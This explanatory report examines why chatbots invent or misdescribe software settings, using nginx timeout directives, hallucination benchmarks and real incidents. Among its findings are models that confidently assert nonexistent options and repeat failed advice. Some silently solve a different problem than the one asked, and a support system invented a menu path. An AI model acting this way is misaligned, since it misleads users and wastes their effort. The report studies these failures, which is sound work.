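# Why chatbots give confident but wrong answers about software settings, and what retrieval and tools change

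## What does a wrong answer about a software setting look like?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that produce text after training on very large collections of it. People ask them how to configure software, such as which line to add to a file, which flag to type or which menu entry to change. The answers usually read like a manual, but some name settings that do not exist or that do something else. When the user reports that the advice failed, the chatbot may give much the same advice again. Researchers call a statement a hallucination if it has no basis in fact or in the sources the model received.

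### Options and schemas

A configuration option is a named setting that a program reads to decide how to behave. It can be a line in a file, a command-line flag or a menu entry. The web server nginx keeps its options, which its developers call directives, in text files. NGINX, the organisation that publishes the program, gives the simple example `worker_processes 1;`, which consists of a name, a value and a closing semicolon.

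A schema is the formal list of options that a program accepts, with their types, allowed values and required fields. Some schemas are explicit, such as the one in Gateway API's *GEP-1742*, a design document for the part of Kubernetes (a system for running programs across many machines) that routes network traffic. *GEP-1742* defines an option, `timeouts.request`, whose value must match a written pattern of digits and units, so `10s` passes and a bare `10` fails. Setting it to `0s` turns the limit off. nginx's schema is in the program's source code, and most people learn it from reference pages that give each directive's syntax, default value and permitted places. Unlike `timeouts.request`, nginx accepts a bare `10` to mean ten seconds.

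Differences that small decide whether an answer works. *GEP-1742*, which was written by people, contains one. Its chart of nginx's time limits includes `client_headers_timeout`, but the real directive is `client_header_timeout`, without the "s". The document does warn that it records each "setting name or similar". A human reader sees at once which directive is meant, but anyone who copies the name into an nginx configuration file will get an error.

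Values have to be exact too. *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an option called `bloom.error.rate`. Its description suggested a percentage from 0 to 100, but the program expected a fraction from 0 to 1, and GPT-3.5-Turbo marked the valid value 0.01 as a mistake. According to the paper, large systems have hundreds to thousands of options, each of which can have a type, a range, a meaning and dependencies on other options. A correct answer has to respect all of these.

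The correct answer can also depend on the software version. NGINX added the directive `proxy_pass_trailers` in version 1.27.2, so a line that uses it is wrong on a server running an older version. Between January 2025 and July 2026, NGINX's list of directives gained a group whose names begin with `tunnel_` and lost `sticky_cookie_insert`. Another new directive, `proxy_request_dynamic`, works only for paying customers. A question that leaves out the version may have no single correct answer, which is why Lian and colleagues' checking tool requires the user to supply it.

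### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. It uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the answer has reached `proxy_` in a sentence about limits on total time, `total` is a plausible next piece, and after `proxy_total`, `_timeout` is even more plausible. The process doesn't check the finished name against a list of directives. It produces real and invented names through the same steps and in the same code formatting.

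The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The information stored in those weights is the model's parametric knowledge. The training text on configuration includes files in public repositories, documentation, support articles and question-and-answer sites. Closed-book answering means answering from parametric knowledge alone, and it can work very well for a popular option. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply. This can help them catch mistakes, but without outside information the reasoning comes from the same weights as the answer.

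Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), also called retrieval grounding, gives a model documents to answer from. When a user asks a question, software searches a manual or the web and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. These passages can be newer and more exact than anything the model learned in training.

An agent harness is the software around a model that lets it read files, run commands, see the results and try again. For nginx, this could mean checking the installed version, editing the configuration file and testing the edit. A harness can show the model what happens on a particular machine, whereas documents only describe nginx in general. Commercial chatbots mix these modes, sometimes within one conversation, and users cannot always tell which one produced a reply.

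In any of these modes, the model may be right to abstain, by declining to answer or by telling the user that information is missing or that what they asked about does not exist.

### Four kinds of failure

An invented option is a configuration option that the model has hallucinated. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked models for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a made-up JavaScript package for loading settings from a file. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with 671 billion parameters, gave an installation command, a security tip and a configuration example with options named `path`, `encoding` and `debug`. The model probably took these names from dotenv, a real package that has all three options. The 17 models in the study hallucinated on just over half of such impossible requests, which also included requests for algorithms that are impossible to write.

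Sometimes the option is real but belongs to another version or product. For example, a chatbot might tell an nginx user to set `timeouts.request` to `10s`, which is a valid setting in the Gateway API but not in nginx. The user may find documentation for the option and lose an hour before noticing that it describes a different product.

A model can also name a real option in the right product but misdescribe what it does. In nginx, `proxy_connect_timeout` limits how long nginx will wait to establish a connection with another server, and NGINX notes that this limit usually cannot exceed 75 seconds. An answer that recommends raising it to 300 seconds to give a slow report time to finish loading is wrong, because the setting does not control how long the report has to load after the connection is made.

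Dasu and colleagues propose a practical test for whether that last case is a hallucination or an ordinary error. Code contains only an ordinary error if flawless debugging would repair it while leaving in place the packages, functions and facts it relies on. By this test, a wrong number in the right directive is an ordinary error, while an invented name is a hallucination because debugging can't fix it and the name has to be replaced. They count the use of a real function as a hallucination when the model claims behaviour that the function lacks, but as an ordinary error when the choice could satisfy the request under some reading. The line is blurry, and it matters for statistics because a study that counts only nonexistent names will miss real ones that the model misdescribes.

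A chatbot can fail over a whole conversation by repeating troubleshooting advice. For example, a user keeps reporting that a page times out, and the chatbot suggests raising a directive's value, then restarting, then clearing the cache, and then raising the same directive's value again. Each suggestion might be sensible by itself, but the chatbot never uses the user's reports of failure to rule anything out.

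### A time limit that nginx does not have

All of this can happen with one small request. People often run nginx as a proxy: it receives a request from a browser, passes it to another server (the backend) and returns the backend's response. Suppose a user wants nginx to cut off any request that takes more than 30 seconds in total, and a closed-book chatbot suggests this:

```nginx
location / {
    proxy_pass http://127.0.0.1:8080;
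    proxy_total_timeout 30s;
}
```

The name `proxy_total_timeout` looks right because it follows the pattern of real nginx directives such as `proxy_connect_timeout`, `proxy_send_timeout` and `proxy_read_timeout`. But NGINX's *Alphabetical index of directives* did not list it in January 2025 or in July 2026. nginx does have a directive called `proxy_timeout`, which would be another tempting guess, but it exists only in the modules for mail and raw network streams, which don't handle web requests.

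The real directives for web requests measure narrower things:

| Directive | What it limits | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `proxy_connect_timeout` | time to establish a connection with the backend | 60 seconds |
| `proxy_send_timeout` | the gap between two successive writes to the backend | 60 seconds |
| `proxy_read_timeout` | the gap between two successive reads from the backend | 60 seconds |
| `proxy_next_upstream_timeout` | time spent finding a backend that works | no limit |

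Although the last of these sounds closest to a total limit, it covers only the search for a usable server, as the mailing-list contributor reallfqq-nginx (2016) explained in *proxy_read_timeout vs proxy_next_upstream_timeout*.

When the user reports that `proxy_total_timeout` does not work, the chatbot is likely to suggest `proxy_read_timeout 30s;` next and assure the user that it caps the whole request. NGINX's *Module ngx_http_proxy_module* states that this timeout applies to the wait between two successive reads, not to the whole response. nginx closes the connection only if a single wait exceeds the timeout, so the total reading time can approach the timeout multiplied by the number of waits. For example, a backend that sends a little data every 25 seconds, 40 times, keeps the user waiting for 1,000 seconds without triggering a 30-second `proxy_read_timeout`.

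This mistake is hard to catch because the obvious experiment seems to confirm it. Daly (2017), in *is proxy_read_timeout effects for a slow response?*, set the directive to 6 seconds, pointed nginx at a listener that was slow to respond, and found that the timeout took effect. A user who tested the chatbot's claim this way would see the request stop on schedule and conclude that the cap worked. They would discover the mistake only by testing with a response that arrives a little at a time.

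People make this kind of mistake without AI too. In 2023 a user told the nginx mailing list that they had set seven timeouts to 10 seconds, hoping to stop uploads after that time. All seven were real directives, but the log still showed an upload of 32 seconds. In *Limit upload time*, Dounin (2023) replied that the only timeout for the body of a client's request again measures the gap between two reads. The developer suggested limiting the number of connections per client. Another option was to pass uploads straight through and enforce a limit on the backend, though this might use more resources than it saved, because nginx needs far fewer resources than a backend to hold a connection open.

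The chatbot should have answered much as that reply does, by saying that nginx has no such option, listing the nearest ones, and explaining the drawbacks of each. The gap is already recorded on NGINX's public tracker, where the feature request *Restrict Request Response Cycle Length* describes exactly this kind of total limit. A user who can change products could look at the Gateway API's `timeouts.request`, which is meant to cover the whole exchange. But support for it is optional, and a product may start the timer only after the client's full request has arrived.

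### Rejection and silent acceptance

The user of nginx does have one strong protection. NGINX's *Command-line parameters* describes a flag, `-t`, that checks the configuration file. This is a validator, a program that compares a configuration with a schema or a set of rules and needs no AI's judgement to do so. With the invented directive in line 24, the command `nginx -t` would print this:

```
nginx: [emerg] unknown directive "proxy_total_timeout" in /etc/nginx/nginx.conf:24
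nginx: configuration file /etc/nginx/nginx.conf test failed
```

The user learns within a second that the name is wrong and where it is. NGINX's source code also contains a separate message for a real name in the wrong place, "directive is not allowed here", which the borrowed `proxy_timeout` would trigger in a copy of nginx that includes the mail or stream module. The validator can't catch the misdescribed `proxy_read_timeout 30s;` because the file doesn't record what the user intended. The name exists, the value has the right form and the line is in a permitted place, so the test succeeds.

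Even nginx can accept an unknown setting name by accident. In *Nginx accept config with unknown directive*, Efremov reported adding the same meaningless line, beginning with `not_include`, on two servers running the same version of nginx. One server rejected the file and the other accepted it. Dounin pointed out that nginx ends a directive at a semicolon and ignores line breaks. If the previous line lacks its semicolon, nginx reads `not_include` as another value for that line's directive, and some directives accept any word as a value. This is probably why the file passed on one server, but Efremov never sent the full configuration needed to confirm it.

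Other programs routinely ignore options they do not recognise and give no error (silent acceptance). Lian and colleagues reproduce a line of code from YARN, a system for managing clusters of computers, that fetches one setting by its name, `conf.get("yarn.webapp.address")`. A program that reads its configuration only in this way looks up the names it needs and never checks the rest of the file. If someone adds `total_timeout: 30` to such a file, the program starts normally, prints no error and uses its defaults.

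The user then learns almost nothing from trying the advice. If the slow requests continue, the option may be invented, set too high, or unrelated to the cause, and the program behaves identically in each case. If the slow requests happen to stop for an afternoon, the user may credit a line that the program never read. This user can tell the chatbot only that the problem is still there, whereas the nginx user can paste in an error message with a file name and a line number.

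## How often do chatbots invent options, packages and features?

No study seems to have counted how often chatbots invent configuration options in answer to ordinary questions. The closest measurement comes from *Refusing the Impossible*, the benchmark that included the made-up package `dotenv-vault-lite`. Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 impossible programming requests, sent them to 17 models and recorded how often the models detected the problem. Some of the requests name a nonexistent build flag, which is an option that a programmer passes to the tools that turn source code into a working program. These requests come very close to asking about a made-up server setting.

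### A benchmark of requests that nobody can satisfy

One request asks the model to add the `serde_ultra` crate to a program and use it to convert data to JSON, a common text format. Crates are packages of ready-made code that programmers can download and use in the programming language Rust. Rust has a popular crate named `serde`, but nobody has published `serde_ultra`, so an answer that imports it is a hallucination, however sensible the code looks. Dasu and colleagues attached a one-sentence memo to every request explaining why it cannot be satisfied.

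Like this one, more than 100 of the requests name plausible software that does not exist, including packages, build flags, protocols, language features, versions and integrations with other systems. Another 118 ask for something impossible in theory, such as an exact count of the different items in a stream of any length using a fixed amount of memory. The rest include misspelled names of real packages and libraries requested in the wrong programming language.

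A model could get a perfect score on these requests by refusing everything. To catch this, the benchmark also has 91 control requests, which are impossible requests edited slightly to make them possible. In one, a real crate replaces an invented one.

All 17 models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. They date from 2023 to 2026 and have between 6.7 billion and 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Each model answered each request once, closed-book, for a total of 6,137 answers.

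Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then used the memo to judge whether each answer was a hallucination, a refusal or correct. It counted an answer as a hallucination if the model warned that a package might not exist but wrote code for it anyway, and as correct if the model corrected a misspelled name and used the real package. One of the researchers also labelled 138 answers by hand, and the judge agreed with 94% of those labels. That figure may be slightly high, because the researchers reviewed every disagreement with the judge before settling the labels.

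### Larger models still fall for software that does not exist

The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. The best model, MiniMax-M3, hallucinated on 23% of the requests and the worst, CodeLlama 7B, on 90%. The rate also varied by kind of request. Models invented details for 94% of the nonexistent packages on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. The rate was 87% for Rust crates and 86% for integrations with other systems, but 33% for nonexistent parts of Java.

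Dasu and colleagues chart a rate for build flags but don't discuss the figure. They warn against reading much into any one subcategory, since each has only 6 to 20 requests. Their numbers for nonexistent software as a whole average about 72% across the 17 models. The rate for build flags could be well above or below that, since the rates for npm and Java are far apart.

One request was to compile a program with `-Zsecure-runtime`, a made-up Rust compiler flag that supposedly turns on a hardened mode. It fooled 16 of the 17 models. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss 120B said the flag was unstable and needed the "nightly" version of the compiler, which Rust's developers rebuild every day. It gave the commands for installing that version and added a troubleshooting table.

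This wrong answer is convincing because real `-Z` flags do need the nightly version. The standard compiler rejects any `-Z` flag with an error that mentions nightly, so a user who tried `-Zsecure-runtime` would conclude that the chatbot was right and install a second compiler before learning that the flag does not exist.

Larger models did better overall, but most of the improvement was on theory:

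| Size of model | Impossible in theory | Nonexistent software | npm packages and Rust crates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 7 billion parameters (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The link between size and hallucination is statistically significant for the theoretical requests (rank correlation −0.71, p = 0.002). For nonexistent software it is weaker and just misses the usual threshold for significance (−0.47, p = 0.059). The comparison also doesn't isolate size, because Dasu and colleagues ran the twelve smaller models in a compressed form and the five larger ones at full precision.

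Two gpt-oss models that differ mainly in size offer the cleanest comparison. The one with about 120 billion parameters hallucinated on 26% of the theoretical requests, and the one with about 20 billion on 30%. For nonexistent software, the rates were 80% and 79%. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, treated all 22 nonexistent npm packages and Rust crates as real.

A likely reason is that a theoretical impossibility follows from a rule, and a model that has learned the rule can apply it to requests it has never seen. But no rule implies that `serde_ultra` isn't a Rust crate or that `proxy_total_timeout` isn't an nginx directive.

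MiniMax-M3 is the exception. It had the best result in the study, hallucinating on only 31% of the requests for nonexistent software, less than half the average. But it reasons at great length, and on 28 of its 361 requests it used up its whole allowance of text without giving an answer, which a user would notice. Eight of those 28 were controls, which it could have answered. When Dasu and colleagues reran the 28 with an allowance eight times as large, five still got no answer. Long reasoning also does not guarantee a low hallucination rate. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, another reasoning model, hallucinated on 68% of the requests for nonexistent software, while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model of the same size that does not reason first, hallucinated on 37%.

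### What the models noticed

Of the hallucinations, 66% carried no caveat. In another 19%, the model warned that something might be wrong but wrote the code anyway. In 13%, it solved a different problem without saying so. These shares are rough, because the judge and the human labels agreed on these categories only 67% of the time. Still, the models with the lowest hallucination rates also hedged most often when they did hallucinate, so a warning in an otherwise confident answer deserves attention.

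Models usually caught misspellings. They fabricated on 14% of the requests that misspelled a real package, against 94% for correctly spelled npm packages that do not exist. A misspelled name is easy to spot because it is close to one the model has seen many times. So a model would probably do better with `client_headers_timeout`, the slip in the Gateway API's document, than with `proxy_total_timeout`.

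The wording of a request also made a difference. Dasu and colleagues put each request into one of ten templates. Models hallucinated 64% of the time when the template presented the task as routine work, such as writing an example for internal documentation. The rate was 44% when the request was a casual question and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. The 21-point gap between routine work and learning is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 8 to 34), partly because each request appeared in only one template. The direction makes sense, though, because a user who writes "Add the nginx setting that limits total request time" has already assumed the setting exists, while one who asks "Is there an nginx setting that limits total request time?" can simply be told no.

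Most of the hallucinations about nonexistent software would be noticed quickly. In 77% of them, the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist, so it fails before it runs. In another 18%, the model wrote ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it, which a check of package names would not catch. Errors in configuration files are likely to be harder to catch, because some programs silently accept even plainly invented names.

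### Why the rate on ordinary questions is lower

The 54% figure comes from 270 requests that Dasu and colleagues chose because none has a correct solution. They say their rates are specific to this benchmark, so the figure is not the share of all chatbot answers that are made up. On controls with the same style and templates, the same 17 models hallucinated only 5% of the time and wrongly refused one of 1,547.

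How often a user sees a hallucination depends on how often their questions contain a false assumption, which nobody has measured for questions about settings. If one question in twenty did, and models hallucinated on 72% of those questions and 5% of the others, about 8% of all answers would contain a hallucination. More than half of those answers would be replies to questions with no false assumption. If one question in five contained a false assumption, the total would be about 18%. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that the same models' hallucination rate in normal use could be far below 54%.

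Some real questions do resemble the trick ones. A user who wants nginx to cut off requests after 30 seconds in total assumes that a suitable directive exists, even without naming one. People also bring names from old forum posts, other products or earlier chatbot answers. A user who asks what else the nonexistent `proxy_total_timeout` directive can do is sending the kind of request that Dasu and colleagues wrote.

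An older line of research used realistic questions from the start. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models that were among the best at writing code in early 2024. Each model received about 19,000 prompts for Python or JavaScript code. Half came from popular questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of real packages. The researchers checked the packages each model recommended against full lists of existing packages.

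On average, 19.6% of the recommended packages did not exist. The rate was around 5% for commercial models and around 21% for open-weight models. These models are now very old, so the figures are mainly useful as history and as a sign of how much lower the rate can be when prompts aren't designed to elicit invented answers.

The percentages also measure something different from the 54%, because Spracklen and colleagues counted package names and Dasu and colleagues counted answers. If 5% of names are invented and an answer recommends five packages, the chance that at least one is invented is about 23%, assuming errors are independent. The same calculation applies to a configuration file with many lines.

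Comparing names with a list also misses real names that are wrong for the job. In tests by Dasu and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 recommended the Python package `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files. The package exists, but it is a machine learning tool unrelated to oscilloscopes.

Models tend to repeat their inventions. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated a prompt, about 45% of the invented packages appeared again every time. This worries security researchers because an attacker can publish malicious software under a name that models keep inventing and wait for people to install it. For a user with a settings problem, getting the same answer twice is weak evidence that it is right. Asking the model to check its answer may be more useful. ChatGPT and DeepSeek models identified their own invented packages with about 80% accuracy when the researchers asked them afterwards.

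Neither study covers the chatbots most people use today. Dasu and colleagues left out closed models, including the newest from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they gave the models they tested no search or other tools. Spracklen and colleagues tested commercial models, but those were from 2024. The current rate for a paid chatbot with web search could be much lower than either study found.

### Reports from real use

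The best-documented case of an invented feature involves Soundslice, whose software turns photographs of sheet music into music that people can play back and edit. Holovaty (2025), in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, describes finding odd uploads in the company's error logs. They were screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with keyboard characters, which Soundslice had never supported.

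Holovaty, who works on Soundslice, was puzzled for weeks and then tried ChatGPT. It told him to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it, although Soundslice had no such importer. New users were arriving with a false idea of the product, and the company considered putting up disclaimers but built the importer instead. Holovaty was glad to help people but was not sure that a company should develop features in response to misinformation.

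PC Gamer reported around 5 to 10 uploads a day for a month or two, which makes between 150 and 600 images. That is too many for a one-off error, and Holovaty reproduced the advice himself. The error rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many people asked ChatGPT about playing tablature, how many got better advice, or how many gave up before uploading anything. The case also shows how a benchmark can become outdated, since the same ChatGPT answer that was a hallucination before the importer existed is now correct.

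An error by OpenAI's customer support is a closer match to settings. In ZDNET (2025), Tiernan Ray reports receiving an automated support email with instructions to report a bug from inside the ChatGPT app, through an entry in its account or support menu. Ray objected, and the next automated email acknowledged the mistake. A human spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had no dedicated bug-reporting portal for the app's users. OpenAI's support system had invented a menu path in the company's own app, but this is a single case.

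Wrong web links are one kind of chatbot error that has been counted. Fast Company Middle East's *AI chatbots are breaking the web—and forcing a 404 makeover* cites an analysis of 18,000 visits to websites from ChatGPT, in which about one link in 33 was wrong. These errors can be counted because a bad link produces an error on the website's server, where the owner can see it. But an invented nginx directive produces an error on the user's own machine, so nginx's developers don't see it. Soundslice found out about the feature ChatGPT had invented for it only because users had to upload their failed attempts.

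ChatGPT can also send people to something real that cannot help them. In October 2026 the technology news site 404 Media found that people were coming to it for help with technical problems. Koebler (2026), in *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems*, reports that the site had received dozens of messages over a few months that were clearly written by AI. When Koebler and colleagues began asking the senders how they had found the site, the answer was always that a chatbot had recommended it.

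One sender was a man in Russia whose Instagram account had been banned. He asked ChatGPT whether he could email Meta, Instagram's owner, and it reasonably answered that he probably couldn't. Later in the conversation, it suggested that he contact journalists, gave him Koebler's address and wrote the email for him. Another person wrote to a long list of newsrooms because their iPhone had no Verizon service.

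ChatGPT gave a genuine address but wrongly suggested that a newsroom could fix an ordinary support problem. Koebler puts much of the blame on technology companies that make it nearly impossible to reach a human. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (2026) points out that 404 Media reviewed only a small set of conversations and had no sample from which to estimate how common such referrals are. People who ignored the suggestion never appear in the site's inbox. The cases are also about banned accounts and phone service, so they add little evidence about settings.

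Surveys of software developers reach far more people, but they record impressions. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of respondents said they ran into AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", as ADTmag (2026) reports. About 45% said debugging AI-generated code took more time. The 66% figure shows how many respondents met the problem but not how often they met it, and "almost right" covers ordinary bugs as well as invented options.

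Stack Overflow's newest survey, from October 2026, received 30,903 responses. Of those who answered the question on trust, 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it (Stack Overflow, 2026). Only 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions, and 12% do not trust it for most work. Stack Overflow describes this as a huge rise in trust, from 31% of respondents in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026. Much of the rise may come from the wording. The 2026 figure counts everyone who trusts AI under some condition, including the 16% who trust it only for low-risk tasks, while the 2025 results classed people simply as trusting or distrusting its accuracy.

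The respondents are not a random sample of developers either. Our World in Data notes that frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Their experience is also mostly with code. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, and 61% use it for debugging. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, where a wrong server setting would do the most damage.

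## Why are rare and version-specific settings the ones models get wrong?

Three features of training text help explain why models do worse on obscure and version-dependent settings. Many options appear in it only a few times. It mixes material about old and new versions of a program, usually without version labels. Option names also follow patterns, which a model can extend to names that do not exist. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation, mostly on general knowledge and Python code and only occasionally on configuration files.

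### Options that appear only a few times

AI companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot count how often a model has seen a fact. The nanochat family of small models is an exception because it was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of 97 million educational web pages. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) searched that collection for the answers to about 14,000 questions from two standard question sets, Natural Questions and SQuAD.

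For each question, they retrieved the 100 closest pages and kept those that contained the correct answer. Another model then removed pages that contained the answer only by coincidence, such as one that mentions Rihanna without naming the song about her. This left at least one supporting page for 66% of the questions in Natural Questions and 71% of those in SQuAD.

Gu and colleagues then tested nanochat models on the questions without giving them any documents to consult. One model with 1.9 billion parameters gave the exact answer to 19.6% of the Natural Questions items that had a supporting page, and to 0.8% of those that had none. On SQuAD the figures were 11.4% and 1.5%. Among the supported questions, accuracy was more than twice as high when the answer appeared on more than 50 pages as when it appeared on 1 to 5. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, got almost everything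 wrong, so they showed no such rise.

When the researchers gave the 1.9-billion-parameter model a passage containing the answer, its score on the supported Natural Questions items rose to 46.8%. Frequency then mattered less, though models still did better on answers they had seen often. In another version of the same model, accuracy fell from 49% with only the right passage to 38% when four irrelevant passages separated that passage from the question.

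These are trivia questions, and nanochat is much smaller than a commercial chatbot. The 2.2-billion-parameter versions recalled more than the 1.9-billion ones from the same collection, so a leading chatbot will recall many facts that nanochat missed, but it should still miss rarer ones. The study also compared questions without changing how often their answers appeared, so questions with common answers may be easier for other reasons.

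A theorem about facts seen only once in training also links rarity to errors, as do tests in which models made fewer valid calls to rarely used cloud services. *CodegenBench* (2026) had nine leading models write code for three computer platforms. Their performance fell most on Sunway, which has the least public documentation and example code. Sunway may also be harder to program, so scarcity is probably only part of the reason.

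The most direct evidence on whether a configuration option's popularity matters is a few years old. Lian and colleagues tested Ciri, their AI tool for checking configuration files, on ten systems such as PostgreSQL and Redis. They ran it with eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. They couldn't see the training data, so they measured an option's popularity by the number of Google results for its exact name.

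The mistakes the models caught tended to involve more popular options than the mistakes they missed. But the models also raised more false alarms about popular options. If popularity only made the models more accurate, they should have raised fewer. They seem to have been more likely to flag a popular option whether or not its value was wrong, possibly because people write about an option mostly when it causes trouble, so popular options appear alongside many complaints.

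### Do models know which options matter?

No later study seems to have repeated the Google comparison on newer models. *Prompting for Performance*, by Spieker, Matricon and colleagues (2025), comes closest. It examined what models know about the options of real programs, and its main example was x264, a widely used video encoder with dozens of options. The researchers asked four models, 20 times each, to list the options that most increase bitrate, the amount of data used per second of video.

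Each model's top five was fairly consistent across its answers, but the options below that varied a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 46 different options in 20 answers. The models agreed that `crf`, `preset` and `qp` matter, and measurements supported putting `crf` first. Most models then ranked `preset` above `qp`, but `qp` ranked higher in the measurements.

This roughly fits the frequency explanation, because tutorials tend to discuss a program's few most important options and leave the rest to the manual. Spieker and colleagues did not count how often each option appears online, though, so they did not test the explanation directly.

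The models did much worse when they had to compare whole configurations. In one test, they saw two configurations for one of eight programs, including x264 and the database SQLite, and picked the one they expected to perform better. The five models' average scores ranged from 1.46 to 1.52, where 1 means always picking the better one and 1.5 is chance. When they ranked five configurations, they placed the best one at an average position of 2.75 to 3.19, where chance gives 3. The models could name influential options but couldn't work out how a particular combination would behave.

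The models looked best when Spieker and colleagues asked them for a complete x264 command for each of 30 videos. The models gave valid configurations that raised the bitrate well above the default. Producing larger output is easy, though, because a user can do it by setting one well-known option, `crf` or `qp`, to 0. Adding x264's full help text to the prompt made no significant difference. Spieker and colleagues suggest that the models may already have learned that text in training. That is plausible for such a popular program, so the result is weak evidence about whether help text would matter for an obscure one.

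### Old and new versions side by side

A popular option can also go wrong if its correct form has changed. HTTP/2 is a newer version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, and nginx users long turned it on with this line:

```nginx
listen 443 ssl http2;
```

In June 2023, Zhuravlev (2023), in *[PATCH] Documented the http2 directive*, updated nginx's manual for a new directive that appeared in version 1.25.1. The manual's example became:

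```nginx
listen 443 ssl;
http2 on;
```

The patch also deprecated the old form, meaning that people should stop using it. But on a server older than 1.25.1, the new form fails with an "unknown directive" error. Which form is better therefore depends on the server's version, which a configuration file usually doesn't contain. The manual gives the version in which the directive appeared, but a model also learns from many forum posts and copied files that give no version.

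Training teaches a model to predict text in roughly the proportions it occurs. If 95 of every 100 training files that turn on HTTP/2 use the old line, the model will be much more likely to produce that line. Including "nginx 1.28" in the question can shift the probabilities, but only if the model has learned to connect that number with the new form. Later stages of training and long reasoning can help, but neither adds the missing labels to the original text.

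This mistake is mild, because newer versions of nginx still accept the old line. Pingle (2024), in *Update nginx HTTP2 syntax*, reported that nginx was logging a warning about the old line in pfSense, a firewall product, more than a year after the change. The warning includes the replacement syntax. A chatbot causes more trouble here by giving the newest syntax to someone with an older server than by giving the outdated syntax to someone with a new one.

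Researchers have studied version errors most closely in Python libraries. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 problems about changes that broke existing code in 26 libraries. Each prompt names the version to use, and the researchers ran every answer against that version. They chose releases from 2014 to 2023, which were probably in most of the models' training data, to test whether a model can write code for the right version when it was trained on several.

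One problem requires a chart made with version 0.13.0 of the Seaborn library. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with `bw=1.5`, but that version replaces `bw` with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. This closely resembles a configuration error because `bw` is a named setting that was correct in earlier releases.

The largest commercial models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 48% to 51% of the problems, and OpenAI's o1 did best at 51.2%. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. The problems are also hard by design, because each one concerns a breaking change. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026), which built a newer benchmark of this kind, removed tasks where a model's solution passed on both the old and new versions. Much code does run on both, so the failure rate in everyday use should be much lower than half.

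Models that were good at general programming were not necessarily good at handling specific versions. Their scores on *GitChameleon 2.0* correlated only weakly with their scores on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test (0.21, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

Accuracy also depended on the kind of change. Models did best, at around 55% to 65%, when a function kept its name but changed its behaviour, and worst, at around 25% to 50%, on newly added features. A new feature has had little time to appear in tutorials and other people's code, so this result could reflect rarity as much as confusion between versions. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark, LibEvolutionEval, also found lower accuracy on recent releases with little coverage in training data.

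When Misra and colleagues showed models the error from a failed test and let them try again, GPT-4.1's score rose from 48.5% to 63.4%. This suggests that models have sometimes learned the right form but fail to produce it on the first try. The evidence is weak, though, because an error message can contain the answer. For example, the message for the Seaborn problem names `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` as the parameters to use.

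### When the model is told about the change

If the only problem were that models confuse versions, telling them what changed should mostly fix it. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Lag Behind* with 270 real changes to Python libraries, all released after December 2023 so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. They described each change in the prompt and asked 11 models for a working example.

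On average, 75% of the examples used the change at least in part, but only 43% ran successfully. Full documentation raised the success rate to 66%. When models failed to use a change, 16% of the failures came from using the old function and 42% from leaving out the required function. The share from old functions would have been higher without the 97 changes that added something entirely new, because those had no old version to use. Still, outdated knowledge explains only some of the errors. Most of the models were small or old, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini.

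Outdated answers were common in earlier models. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that 37.4% of GPT-3.5's predicted function calls involved deprecated functions. Some researchers now try to remove the old knowledge from models. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) argues that correcting a model's output during generation leaves the outdated pattern in its weights. For settings, removing old knowledge completely could cause new errors, because someone running nginx 1.24 still needs the old `http2` line.

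Ciri offers a small test of versions on real configuration options. Lian and colleagues planted options that did not belong in the stated version, either because developers had removed them or because they had not yet added them. They scored the models with F1, which combines how many mistakes a model finds with how many of its accusations are right, and reaches 1 for a perfect result:

| Kind of mistake | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | CodeLlama 34B |
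|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type of value | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Number out of range | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Option from the wrong version | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

A model can often detect a wrong type of value from general knowledge, because a setting such as a port number follows the same rules in every program. Detecting that an option was added one release too late requires a detail of that program's history, which may appear in only one line of its release notes. The gap in scores is large, but each system had at most four files with wrong versions, so the exact scores for them are uncertain.

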